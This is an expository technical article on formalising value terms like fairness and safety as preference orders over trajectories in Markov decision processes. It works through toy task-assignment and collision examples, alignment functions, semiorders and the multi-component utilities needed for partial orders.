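# Defining value terms such as fairness and safety as preference orders over behaviour in Markov decision processes

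## Value words, sequential decisions and orderings: the background

Value words such as "fairness" and "safety" name qualities that people want in the behaviour of artificial agents. One way to give such a word a definite meaning is to take a particular decision problem and rank the agent's possible courses of behaviour. To define "fairness", for example, one specifies for every pair of courses which is fairer, or that the two are equally fair. This ranking is the meaning of "fairness" in that problem. Researchers in artificial intelligence express the idea using Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of choices made in sequence, and take the notion of a ranking from the theory of preference.

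Value words need precise definitions because a program cannot act on the word alone. Suppose software assigns an unpleasant office chore every morning. The instruction "be fair" does not settle whether it should alternate strictly or only even things out over a month, or whether a colleague who did the chore all last year should get a rest. Similarly, "be safe" does not settle whether a delivery robot should take a route that risks one hard crash or one that risks several light scrapes. Someone has to supply a test that a computer can use to decide which of two courses of behaviour is fairer or safer.

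### One word, several meanings

Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, treat values as "human abstract concepts that guide behaviour", whose meaning varies by context and over time. Their running example is uHelp, an app Osman helped develop that lets people find help with everyday jobs among their acquaintances. Its first users, a community of single mothers, understood fairness as balanced give and take, so nobody should keep asking for help without ever offering any. A community that supports older people later considered the app, but this rule did not suit it because its older members mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer. For that community, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Someone who requests ten lifts and offers none would be acting unfairly by the mothers' definition but not by the second community's. As van der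 Weide, Dignum and colleagues put it in *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, agents may agree on having a value but disagree about what constitutes it.

Osman and d'Inverno make each meaning computable by attaching a checkable property to it. For the division of work, the property is that the actual distribution of tasks over volunteers differs from a uniform one by less than a set threshold. For give and take, the condition as printed is that the ratio of a member's requests to the member's offers exceeds 1, and the score rises with the ratio. The greedy member whom the mothers wanted to stop therefore scores highest. This looks like a slip, and a harmless one in an illustration, but a direct comparison would expose it immediately. Shown one member who asks ten times and offers twice, and another who does the reverse, any of the mothers could have said which was being fair.

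### A decision problem with two steps

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and usually a reward function. The transition function gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that the agent reaches state s′ after taking action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because, given s and a, this probability does not depend on earlier states or actions.

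The smallest useful example for fairness has one state and two steps. At each step, the agent assigns a burdensome task to either person A or person B. Both actions return the agent to the same state with probability 1.

A trajectory is a finite sequence of state-action pairs, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on, that describes one possible course of behaviour from start to finish. The state never changes in the example, so the actions alone identify the four trajectories, AA, AB, BA and BB. The number of trajectories doubles with each further step. Ten steps give 1,024 trajectories and over half a million pairs to compare, so nobody writes out such rankings by hand for a problem of realistic size.

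A similar problem illustrates safety. It also has one state and two steps, and each step either has a collision (c) or has none (n), so the possible trajectories are cc, cn, nc and nn. For simplicity, c and n are the agent's two actions, as if its choice alone determined whether it collides.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the policy depends only on the current state, then in the task problem it is a single number, the probability p of choosing A, which the agent applies independently at both steps. A policy that also depends on the earlier assignment can, for instance, always pick whoever did not get the task the first time. Both kinds of policy produce a probability distribution over trajectories. In larger problems, chance in the environment also affects the trajectory, so even an agent that never randomises cannot be sure which one it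 will produce.

A Markov reward function assigns a number R(s, a) to each state-action pair, whatever came before. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones:

G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Suppose the agent receives 1 each time A gets the task and 0 each time B does. The four trajectories then have these probabilities and returns:

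| Trajectory | Probability if the agent picks A with probability p | Return without discount | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | p² | 2 | 1.9 |
| AB | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 |
| BA | (1 − p)p | 1 | 0.9 |
| BB | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 |

AB and BA tie without the discount, which separates them by making an early reward count for more than a late one. In reinforcement learning, an agent uses trial and error to learn a policy that maximises expected return.

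Reward has a privileged place in reinforcement learning. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, trace this to the "reward hypothesis", the assumption that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. They also have practical reasons for studying Markov rewards. These express the immediate worth of a state of affairs, and a reward that depended on the whole history would be much harder to learn because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length. The paper takes the reward function out of the MDP, which lets it ask separately what the task is and which reward, if any, conveys it to a learning agent. Anyone who wants to define "fairness" by a ranking needs the same separation, because the ranking defines the task and has to be in place before anyone can judge whether a reward conveys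 it.

### Completeness, transitivity and ties

Ranking all behaviours captures distinctions that naming only the best one leaves out. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known textbook problem, a small grid with a goal square and a square on fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" picks out the best behaviour but does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the starting square. This gap matters more than usual for value words, since much of what people want from "safe" is that an agent which falls short of the ideal does so in the less harmful way.

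The notation τ ≼ τ′ means that trajectory τ′ is at least as good as trajectory τ in the respect being judged. The relation is complete if, for any two trajectories, τ ≼ τ′ or τ′ ≼ τ holds. The trajectories tie if both hold, and τ′ is strictly better if only τ ≼ τ′ holds. The relation is transitive if τ ≼ τ′ and τ′ ≼ τ″ together imply τ ≼ τ″. A weak order is a complete and transitive relation, so it ranks all trajectories and allows ties.

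Speed is a simple example. If A needs ten minutes for the task and B needs twenty, ordering trajectories by total time puts AA first, AB and BA tied second, and BB last, so all six pairs of distinct trajectories are comparable. Suppose instead that someone judged AB better than AA, BB better than AB, and AA better than BB. Each judgement might look reasonable on its own, but together they would violate transitivity, and none of the three trajectories could be the best. In the safety problem, counting collisions gives a weak order with nn first, cn and nc tied, and cc last.

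A partial preorder keeps transitivity and counts every trajectory as at least as good as itself, but it may leave some pairs incomparable. For example, one assignment could count as at least as good as another only if neither person does more work under it. AB and BA are then equally good, since each person does one task either way. The other five pairs are incomparable. Going from AA to AB, for instance, gives A less work and B more, and the rule provides no way to weigh one change against the other. But in the safety problem, a similar rule, under which a run is at least as good as another only if it is no worse at either step, leaves only cn and nc incomparable. The run nn is better than all the others, and cc is worse than all the others.

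Incomparability is easy to confuse with a tie, but the two have different logical consequences. A partial preorder can rank AB above AA and leave BB incomparable with both. If BB tied with both, transitivity would force AA and AB to tie as well. A person who expresses no preference between two trajectories may therefore mean that they tie or that they are incomparable, and a weak order can represent only the tie.

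Four trajectories admit 75 different weak orders, 24 of them without ties, and 355 partial preorders, including the weak orders. Even in a problem this small, defining "fairness" as a weak order means choosing one of 75 possible meanings.

Completeness is the more demanding of the two conditions. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) grant that human preferences may be incomplete at the moment of acting, because some values are hard to compare and much depends on context. They still use weak orders, noting that people expect software agents to be "locally coherent".

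### Where the proposal came from

Researchers defined values as preferences before the idea was applied to decision processes. In *Practical Reasoning Using Values* (2009), van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues discussed artificial agents that argue about what to do and justify an action by the values it promotes. Designers of such agents usually took for granted the function that determines which values an action promotes. Van der Weide and colleagues objected that this function is itself open to debate, because values are abstract and can be interpreted in many ways. They therefore defined values as preferences and supplied argument schemes for reasoning about them. In *Value alignment* (2021), Sierra, Osman and colleagues quantified such preferences by assigning a number between −1 and 1, for each agent and each value, to how much the agent prefers one state of the world to another. Someone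 who values equality between men and women, for example, prefers a state in which both get the same pay. This work belongs to a wider programme on "value-aware" AI. *Awareness in robotics* (2024) describes a value-aware system as one that represents the relevant values and uses that representation both to reach decisions and to justify them, which is more than well-aligned behaviour requires. The roadmap in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (2025) accordingly begins with systems that learn the relevant values and model them through a formal semantics.

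Reinforcement learning practitioners had meanwhile taken a more direct approach and written the value into the reward. The review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) found many cases in which designers added an ethical reward to the ordinary ones for profit or efficiency. The result is a multi-objective MDP, whose reward is a vector with one component for each objective, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) calls it a popular way to add a moral dimension. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend vector rewards where values or stakeholders conflict, and *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a component for each virtue. A vector keeps fairness and efficiency separate, but the designer may still have chosen the fairness numbers arbitrarily. Holgado-Sánchez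 and colleagues (2025) started instead with a weak order for each value over "entities", such as the routes a traveller could take or the outcomes of a government policy. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, then applied the definition to the trajectories of an MDP. The companion article by Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begins with a numerical function for each value and derives the ranking from it. Starting with the order has the advantage that fairness scores can be checked against it, and are wrong if they rank two trajectories the opposite way.

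### From a word to a policy

In the order-first version the definition of a value word and its use by an agent form a chain:

value label → weak order over trajectories → alignment function → Markov reward function → policy

To define "safety" in the collision problem, somebody first ranks the trajectories cc, cn, nc and nn, for example by the number of collisions. An alignment function then gives each trajectory a number that rises with its place in the ranking, such as −2 for cc, −1 for cn and nc, and 0 for nn. The values −50, −1 and 0 would also work. A reward function has to reproduce the ranking from single steps, and here a reward of −1 for each collision and 0 otherwise does so. Finally, a learning algorithm searches for a policy with the highest expected return. In this problem, such a policy never collides.

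Each link generally adds a commitment that the previous link did not contain, even though every link looks easy in the collision problem. The order does not specify how much worse two collisions are than one. Any alignment function does, and the size of that gap matters once a policy has to weigh a small chance of something terrible against a large chance of something merely bad. Writing a reward function means assuming that the worth of a step does not depend on the steps before it. This is plausible for collisions but much less so for the burdensome task, where whether it is fair to give B the second turn seems to depend on who had the first.

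## A weak order over trajectories for each value

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start with a list of value labels, which are only names at this stage, and a set 𝒯 of trajectories in an MDP. Their Definition 3.1 gives each label v its own weak order ≼ᵥ over 𝒯, where τ ≼ᵥ τ′ means that τ′ is at least as aligned with v as τ is. If v is "fairness", for example, τ ≼ᵥ τ′ means that τ′ is at least as fair as τ.

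Such a list contains much less than people usually expect from a value word. For one thing, it doesn't record how much better one trajectory is than another, as the collision problem showed. Drago, Mussi and Metelli note in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* that stating a preference only requires deciding which trajectory is better, whereas writing down a utility or a reward also requires deciding by how much.

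A weak order also has no threshold for "fair enough" or "safe enough". In Osman and d'Inverno's test for an even division of work, the score is 1 when the distance Δ from a uniform division is 0, falls to 0 at the limit ε and reaches −1 at the largest possible distance. Two communities with different limits would disagree about which divisions are fair, but they would rank all divisions the same way because the score falls as Δ grows whatever the limit is. A weak order records only this shared ranking. Because it omits the limits, a trajectory can rank first for a value and still satisfy that value poorly. If a rota permits only AA or BB and fairness means equal workload, the two tie for first place even though both are unfair.

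The orders for different values also have no common scale. For example, we cannot use the fairness and safety orders to decide whether a fairer rota is worth an extra collision.

Abel and colleagues, who also rank trajectories, fix the number of steps and the starting state. Definition 3.1 allows any set of trajectories, so the order may have to compare runs of different lengths. A ten-step run with one collision is safer than a thousand-step run with two if we count collisions, but less safe if we measure collisions per step. A trajectory here ends with a state and an action, so it leaves out the state that the last action leads to. Nothing is lost in the collision problem, because c is itself an action. But a modeller who represents a crash as a state would have to add a closing step, because otherwise a run that ends in a crash could look the same as one that narrowly avoids it.

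### Four orders for two words

The two toy problems are small enough to write the orders out in full. In the table, ~ marks a tie and ≻ means "ranks strictly above".

| Value word | Reading | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Equal workload | AB ~ BA ≻ AA ~ BB |
| Fairness | Balanced give and take, when A has received all the benefits | AA ≻ AB ~ BA ≻ BB |
| Safety | As few collisions as possible | nn ≻ nc ~ cn ≻ cc |
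| Safety | No collision at all | nn ≻ nc ~ cn ~ cc |

Both readings of fairness come from the uHelp communities. For give and take, suppose that A has received two favours and B none. Under AA, A returns both favours. After AB or BA, A still owes one favour and B has done one without having received any. After BB, A owes two and B has done two. The two fairness orders agree on only three of the six pairs, ranking AB and BA equally and each of them above BB. They contradict each other on AA against AB and on AA against BA, because AA is the best trajectory under give and take but among the worst under the other reading.

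The order given by a rule such as give and take depends on past favours, though. If A and B had received one favour each, the same rule would put AB and BA on top and tie AA with BB, which is the equal-workload order. The four trajectories do not include past favours, so the modeller has to fix them in the problem description or record them in the state. If they are recorded in the state, 𝒯 also contains trajectories that start with different debts, and the order has to rank those against one another too.

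The two safety orders never rank two trajectories in opposite ways, but "no collision at all" ties cc with nc and cn, while the collision count ranks cc below both. An agent that follows "no collision at all" therefore has no safety reason to avoid a second collision after the first.

On another reading, from Adams's theory of equity, a distribution is fair if everyone has the same ratio of outcomes to inputs. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) introduced a metric based on this theory in response to a first round of evaluations. A person's outcomes are the tasks they complete, weighted by how much they like them, and their inputs are their capabilities. Suppose A and B like the task equally but A is twice as capable. The ratios for A and B are then proportional to 1 and 0 under AA, ½ and 1 under AB or BA, and 0 and 2 under BB. Ranking by the gap between the ratios gives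 a third order for fairness, AB ~ BA ≻ AA ≻ BB.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a problem in which two meanings of "fair" rank the same two allocations in opposite orders. Three people divide six goods, which they value differently. The first allocation gives them goods they value at 52, 48 and 51. It is envy-free, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's share, and it maximises both the total and the smallest individual payoff. The second gives each person goods they value at 45. If "fair" means equal, the second allocation is fairer, even though all three people are worse off under it. But one person values another's share at 47 under the equal split, so the first allocation is fairer if "fair" means envy-free.

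Established measures can also give different results. For income inequality, *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* lists the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index among many others. The Palma ratio compares the income of the richest tenth with that of the poorest 40 per cent. A small transfer from a household in the eighth income decile to one in the sixth therefore lowers the Gini index but leaves the Palma ratio unchanged.

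All of these orders satisfy Definition 3.1. Even an order that ranks AA and BB above AB and BA would satisfy it as a definition of "fairness". Choosing among the orders is the substantive ethical step, and the formalism does not help with it.

It also matters who makes that choice. In Osman and d'Inverno's framework, stakeholders discuss and agree on the abstract concepts, while engineers define the properties that make them computable. For uHelp, this could leave an engineer to decide whether "giving" means offering to help or being chosen to help. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community that starts by counting only the times a member was chosen. Some members volunteer but never get picked, so the system stops them from asking for help, and the community adds a property that counts offers. Whether to count offers is a judgement about fairness, which the members could have made themselves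 by comparing two people's records.

### Why whole trajectories

The task problem has only one state, so an order over states would have nothing to rank. An order over single actions would not work either, because the fairness of one turn depends on the turns before it. A modeller could add a tally of past tasks to the state, but the states would then be summaries of trajectories, and the modeller would have to know in advance what the tally must record.

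Sierra and colleagues started from preferences between states. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) builds on that approach to score norms. It averages the degrees of preference over the transitions in a path, then over all the paths a norm allows. In its example, a car can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. "Always drive slow" keeps the car safe and scores 0. "Drive fast when safe" allows two transitions with negative degrees of preference, from safe to unsafe (−0.2) and from unsafe to an accident (−0.4). Averaged over four possible paths, this norm scores about −0.22.

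Averaging ranks the two norms in the example sensibly, but it ranks some individual paths strangely. The path from safe through unsafe to accident averages −0.3. If the car then stays in the accident state for eight more steps, with no further change in preference, the average rises to −0.06, so the longer path counts as safer. If returning from unsafe to safe adds back the 0.2, a drive with a near miss scores the same as one without. Someone who compared the whole paths directly would probably avoid both mistakes.

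Single actions are a special case of trajectories. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe in their companion article that an order over trajectories of length 1 is a ranking of state-action pairs. But the ranking of single steps does not determine the ranking of longer trajectories. On the equal-workload reading, the one-step trajectories A and B tie, since one person does one task either way, yet AB ranks above AA. Whether rewards for single steps can reproduce a given order is therefore a separate question.

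The other option is to rank policies. Abel and colleagues consider orders over deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. The task problem has exactly two of these, "always A" and "always B", which produce AA and BB, so an order over them leaves out AB. Allowing more policies removes this limit but makes policies harder to judge. Consider a policy that tosses a coin and gives both tasks to the loser. A and B can expect the same amount of work, but the division is always unequal. Ranking this policy means deciding how much the coin toss counts, as well as what a fair division is. An order over trajectories lets people settle what a fair division is first, but it cannot represent the fairness of the toss. It is also easier to collect, because people can compare two trajectories directly, whereas a policy is a rule for every situation, including many that never come up.

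### Acceptable sets and constraints

A simpler definition of "safe" would be a list of acceptable trajectories. Any such list amounts to a weak order with two levels, as Abel and colleagues note for their sets of acceptable policies. Equal workload has only two levels in the two-step problem, so the list {AB, BA} separates the trajectories just as the order does. Collision counting has three levels, so the list {nn} would not distinguish one collision from two, and {nn, nc, cn} would not distinguish one collision from none. To turn the three-level order into a list, someone has to decide how many collisions are acceptable.

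A constraint uses such a list more strictly, removing everything unacceptable from consideration so that no gain in speed or fairness can justify a collision. The order for "no collision at all" separates the same trajectories, but it only ranks cn below nn and leaves open whether some other value could make up for the difference. Anyone who thinks of safety as a hard limit will find this too weak. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention constraints as another way researchers have represented values.

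A constraint cannot rank the available trajectories when all of them violate it. If the brakes fail and the first collision is certain, only cn and cc remain. The constraint excludes both, but the collision count still ranks cn above cc. A trajectory order can include such a fallback explicitly. Abel and colleagues give the example of a task in which the agent should reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reach a subgoal in under twenty.

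### Pairs without an answer

Completeness requires every two trajectories to be comparable, but some pairs do not seem to be. Take the delivery robot that can risk one hard crash or several light scrapes, and write each run as (crashes, scrapes). Almost everyone would agree that (0, 2) is safer than (0, 3), but many people would not know whether (1, 0) is safer than (0, 3).

Suppose the robot's owner has no opinion on whether (0, 3) or (1, 0) is safer, and someone records this as a tie. Since (0, 2) is safer than (0, 3), transitivity makes it safer than (1, 0). By the same reasoning, (1, 0) is safer than (0, 4). The recorded tie therefore treats one crash as exactly as unsafe as three scrapes, a judgement the owner never made.

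Drago and colleagues consider incomparable pairs common in human feedback and find it surprising that existing work overlooks them. They use a partial preorder instead. One run of the robot could count as at least as safe as another if it has no more crashes and no more scrapes. This leaves (1, 0) incomparable with (0, 2), (0, 3) and (0, 4), and doesn't set how many scrapes are as bad as one crash. There may then be no best trajectory, only several that no other trajectory beats. A single number per trajectory also cannot represent such a relation, which needs several utilities for each.

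The robot has to take some route, so its designer cannot avoid a choice. This does little to support completeness, because a forced choice is poor evidence of a judgement about safety. Philosophers' standard test for telling a tie from a lack of comparison is to improve one option slightly. If the owner considered (1, 0) and (0, 3) equally safe, the owner should judge (0, 2), with one scrape fewer, to be safer than (1, 0). An owner who still cannot say which is safer probably did not regard the original two as equal.

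Many gaps in a ranking exist only because nobody has compared the pair yet. Abel and colleagues also work with partial orders, but they only require a reward to respect the pairs that the order ranks, so it may rank the remaining pairs in any way. Drago and colleagues require the utilities to reproduce the incomparable pairs too. In longer problems, most gaps will be pairs that nobody has compared, and filling them in later does no harm. The objection to Definition 3.1 depends on pairs that people still cannot rank after careful thought. How common such pairs are for words like "fairness" and "safety" is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between the two.

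### Cycles and unnoticeable differences

Some rules that sound reasonable are not transitive. Suppose three people share six tasks, and one division counts as fairer than another if it gives most of them less work. Under this rule, the workloads (1, 2, 3) are fairer than (2, 3, 1), which are fairer than (3, 1, 2), which are fairer than (1, 2, 3). Condorcet found the same cycle in majority voting. The cycle seems to be a good reason to drop the rule rather than transitivity, because the three divisions differ only in who gets which workload, and a sensible fairness order would tie them.

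Ties cause more trouble, because a weak order requires indifference to be transitive. R. Duncan Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) gives the example of several hundred cups of coffee, each with very slightly more sugar than the one before. Someone who likes one cube of sugar and dislikes five cannot tell neighbouring cups apart, and so is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, that person would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they clearly prefer the first.

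Suppose the task problem runs for 100 steps and a judge overlooks any difference of five tasks or fewer. The judge finds it equally fair to give A 50 tasks or 54, and equally fair to give A 54 or 58, but considers 50 fairer than 58. No weak order fits these three answers, because ties in a weak order are transitive. A weak order that kept all the judge's ties would tie 50 with 51, 51 with 52 and so on up to 100, making an even split exactly as fair as giving A every task.

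Luce called a relation of this kind a semiorder. On a finite set of trajectories, it is given by a score u and a threshold δ. Trajectory τ′ is strictly better than τ if u(τ′) > u(τ) + δ, and the judge is indifferent if the scores differ by δ or less. For the judge of workloads, u is minus the distance from 50 and δ is 5. Strict preference is still transitive, because two gaps that each exceed δ add up to more than δ, but indifference may not be, because two gaps below δ can also add up to more than δ. There are 183 semiorders on four trajectories, of which 75 are weak orders.

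How serious a problem this is for Definition 3.1 depends on why the judge sees no difference. If there is a difference and the judge fails to notice it, fairness itself may still form a weak order, and the threshold describes how small a difference the judge can detect. Luce showed how to recover the underlying order from indirect evidence. The judge sees no difference between 50 and 54 when comparing them directly, but ranks 50 above 58 and does not rank 54 above 58, so 50 belongs above 54. Similarly, 54 belongs above 58 because the judge ranks 50 above 58 but not above 54. This method requires extra comparisons, since every close pair needs a third trajectory to separate it.

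A threshold could also explain the responses of the robot's owner, who may not care about a single scrape. Testing a larger improvement would help to tell the two explanations apart. If the owner cannot choose between one crash and thirty scrapes, and still cannot choose when the thirty scrapes are reduced to three, the owner is unlikely to be overlooking the difference.

The objection is stronger if people notice the difference but think it does not matter. They may think that four tasks in a hundred have no bearing on fairness. Luce's repair then gives the wrong result, because it ranks 50 strictly above 54 when they consider the two equally fair. A weak order could partly match their judgement by grouping workloads into bands, say 50 to 54 and 55 to 59. But it would then rank 54 strictly above 55, a difference of one task, while treating 50 and 54 as equal.

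## Grounding functions: turning the orders into numbers

Most learning algorithms maximise a number, so they cannot use a ranking directly. An alignment function for a value v, written 𝒜ᵥ, gives every trajectory in 𝒯 a real number that matches its place in v's order:

τ ≼ᵥ τ′ if and only if 𝒜ᵥ(τ) ≤ 𝒜ᵥ(τ′)

The condition runs both ways, so tied trajectories get equal numbers and a strictly better trajectory gets a strictly higher one.

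Most problems involve several values. In their Definition 3.2, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call a set of weak orders, one for each value label, a grounding. The corresponding grounding function G is the vector of alignment functions. In the task problem, the equal-workload order for "fairness" and the order by total time for "speed" together form a grounding. One possible grounding function scores fairness as 1 for an even division and 0 otherwise, and speed as minus the total number of minutes, with ten minutes for each of A's tasks and twenty for each of B's:

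G(AA) = (0, −20), G(AB) = G(BA) = (1, −30), G(BB) = (0, −40)

In the companion article by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, which starts from the functions instead, any function from trajectories to real numbers counts as an alignment function. The two approaches are not interchangeable, because every weak order on a finite set has infinitely many alignment functions.

### Why a finite weak order always has an alignment function

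Let N(τ) be the number of trajectories in 𝒯 that rank no higher than τ, including τ itself. If τ ≼ τ′, then by transitivity every trajectory counted in N(τ) is also counted in N(τ′), so N(τ) ≤ N(τ′). If τ ≼ τ′ is false, then τ′ ≼ τ by completeness, so every trajectory counted in N(τ′) is also counted in N(τ). But τ itself is counted only in N(τ), so N(τ) > N(τ′). N is therefore an alignment function. For equal workload, N is 4 for AB and BA, and 2 for AA and BB.

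Drago and colleagues suggest a quicker method, which is to sort the trajectories from best to worst and give the i-th one the number |𝒯| − i. For AB, BA, AA and BB in that order, this gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, so in both ties the tied trajectories get different numbers. The method works if we first merge each group of tied trajectories into a single entry.

Conversely, only a weak order can have an alignment function, because the relation ≤ between real numbers is complete and transitive. Anyone who starts from the function therefore implicitly assumes completeness, even for runs the delivery robot's owner could not compare.

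Counting no longer works if 𝒯 is infinite, since N may be infinite too. But a small change covers any countable set, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list. We give the k-th trajectory in the list a weight of 1/2ᵏ and score τ by the total weight of the trajectories that rank no higher than it. The total never exceeds 1, and the same proof works. This covers every MDP with finitely many states and actions, even if the trajectories can be of any finite length.

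### An order that no numbers fit

Suppose the robot's owner decides that a run with fewer crashes is always safer and that scrapes only break ties. This is a lexicographic order, named after the way a dictionary compares first letters before second letters. For a run with c crashes and s scrapes, the score −c − s/(s + 1) expresses this order in a single number. The fraction is always below 1, so one fewer crash outweighs any number of scrapes.

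An order may have no alignment function when it compares quantities that are measured rather than counted. Let x be the injury to people and y the damage to property, where each can be any real number from 0 to 1. Suppose less injury is always safer, and less damage is safer when injury is equal. An alignment function for this order would score (x, 0) strictly above (x, 1) for every x, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different values of x could not overlap, because every run with less injury would score above every run with more. Each gap would contain a rational number, so every x would need a different one. But the rational numbers are countable and the real numbers from 0 to 1 are not, so no such function exists.

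*Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) attributes the failure to a lack of separability. An order is separable if there is a countable set of marker trajectories such that, whenever one trajectory is strictly better than another, some marker lies between them or ties with one of them. The economist Gerard Debreu established this general condition in the 1950s. *The infinite information gap between mathematical and physical representations* (2022) states the theorem that a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if and only if it is separable. The injury order is not separable, because only runs with injury x lie between (x, 1) and (x, 0), so each of the uncountably many injury levels would need its own marker.

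The choice between the two 2026 papers therefore matters here, since Definition 3.1 allows the injury order as a meaning of "safety" and the companion article's definition excludes it. In practice, though, a program stores measurements to a fixed number of digits, so the set of trajectories is finite and an alignment function exists. If the program records injury and damage as whole numbers, with damage from 0 to 999, the score −(1,000 × injury level + damage level) reproduces the order. With a million levels of damage, the same formula needs a factor of a million. A reader could mistake that factor for a judgement about how much damage is as bad as an injury, although it only reflects the precision of the measurements.

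### How much the order leaves open

The reading of fairness as balanced give and take, AA ≻ AB ~ BA ≻ BB, has three levels. Both of these sets of numbers represent it:

| Trajectory | First alignment function | Second alignment function |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 10 |
| AB | 1 | 1 |
| BA | 1 | 1 |
| BB | 0 | 0 |

The order ranks AA above AB and AB above BB, but it gives no basis for comparing the two gaps. The gaps are equal in the first set, while in the second the upper gap is nine times as large as the lower one.

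If 𝒜 is an alignment function for an order, another function ℬ is one too if and only if ℬ(τ) = φ(𝒜(τ)) for some strictly increasing φ. In the table, φ turns 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 10. Such a φ exists for any two alignment functions of the same order because trajectories with equal 𝒜-scores tie, and so have equal ℬ-scores, while a trajectory with a higher 𝒜-score ranks higher, and so has a higher ℬ-score. Conversely, a strictly increasing φ never changes which of two scores is larger, so ℬ represents the same order as 𝒜. The alignment functions of an order therefore share only its ranking, and can differ in their zero points, their ratios and the sizes of their gaps.

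If two engineers write down different sets from among these, they give "fairness" the same meaning under the order-first paper's definition. But they define different grounding functions under the companion article's, because alignment there measures how much a trajectory promotes or demotes the value.

The better treatment seems to depend on the value. The companion article's running example compares a short drive through a congested city centre with a slightly longer one on the highway. Efficiency is minus the travel time, −1.8 for the city and −2.1 for the highway. Sustainability is minus a fuel cost, −2.0 for the city and −1.2 for the highway. The differences are meaningful because time and fuel have units. Fairness in the task problem has no obvious unit, so an engineer would have to make up how far AA is above AB. It is safer to define only the order for such values. But if an agent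 later adds fairness to another value, the engineer will still have to choose numbers, because the result depends on them.

The companion article defines an agent's overall value system as a weak order and treats two functions as equivalent if they produce the same order. It defines no such equivalence for the alignment functions of single values. This makes sense because a formula then combines those functions' scores, and different scores can give different overall rankings even when they order behaviour the same way for each value.

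### Several numbers for one value

A single score cannot represent a partial preorder with incomparable pairs, so Drago and colleagues use a vector of m numbers, u(τ) = (u₁(τ), …, uₘ(τ)). They call the vector compatible with the preorder if τ ≼ τ′ holds exactly when uᵢ(τ) ≤ uᵢ(τ′) for every component i. Two trajectories are incomparable if each scores higher than the other on some component. For the robot that can crash or scrape, the vector (−crashes, −scrapes) is compatible with the rule that one run is at least as safe as another exactly when it has no more crashes and no more scrapes.

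Under a similar rule in economics, a division becomes more equal when someone who has more gives some to someone who has less and the gap between them shrinks. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) describes an equivalent test for probability distributions, which also applies to workloads. The test compares the load of the busiest person under each division, then the combined load of the busiest two, and so on. One division is at least as equal as another if its total is never larger at any stage.

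Suppose three people share twelve tasks, as (6, 3, 3) or as (5, 5, 2). The busiest person does six tasks under the first division and five under the second, but the busiest two together do nine under the first and ten under the second, so the test leaves the divisions incomparable. Common single-number measures never contradict the test, but they disagree about this pair. Judged by the busiest person's load, (5, 5, 2) is more equal. Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread, is 1.50 bits for (6, 3, 3) and 1.48 for (5, 5, 2), so by that measure (6, 3, 3) is more equal. The Gini index is 1/6 for both. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* concludes that no single function, including entropy, can represent the test faithfully. For three people, a vector with two components can: minus the busiest person's load and minus the combined load of the busiest two.

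The least number of components that will do is the order dimension. To find it, merge tied trajectories and look for the smallest set of complete rankings without ties such that τ′ is above τ in the partial order exactly when it is above τ in all of the rankings. In the collision problem, the rule "no worse at either step" left only cn and nc incomparable. Two rankings reproduce this, written from worst to best:

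cc, cn, nc, nn

cc, nc, cn, nn

Numbering the places in each ranking from 0 to 3 gives the compatible vectors (0, 0) for cc, (1, 2) for cn, (2, 1) for nc and (3, 3) for nn. A single ranking would have to place one of cn and nc above the other, so the order needs two rankings and its order dimension is 2.

Drago and colleagues prove that a compatible utility with this number of components always exists and that none has fewer. Numbering the places in each ranking, as above, gives one with this number. Sorting the trajectories by any one component of a compatible utility, and breaking ties using the others, gives a complete ranking that respects the partial order. Doing this for each component gives a set of rankings that together reproduce the partial order. A utility with fewer components would therefore give a smaller set of rankings, which is impossible because the order dimension is by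 definition the size of the smallest such set.

The proof assumes a finite set of trajectories. On infinite sets, the number of components and the number of rankings can differ. The injury order is a single complete ranking, so its order dimension is 1, but it has no utility. *The infinite information gap between mathematical and physical representations* gives an opposite example, a partial order that two functions represent but that no finite set of rankings reproduces if each ranking must satisfy Debreu's condition.

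Finding the smallest vector is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Even checking whether the order dimension is at most k is NP-hard for any k of 3 or more. Drago and colleagues therefore propose a faster method that may use more components than necessary. It covers the trajectories with as few chains as possible, where a chain is a set in which every two trajectories are comparable. For each chain, it builds a complete ranking that puts each member above every trajectory incomparable with it. Two incomparable trajectories never share a chain, so each is above the other in at least one ranking.

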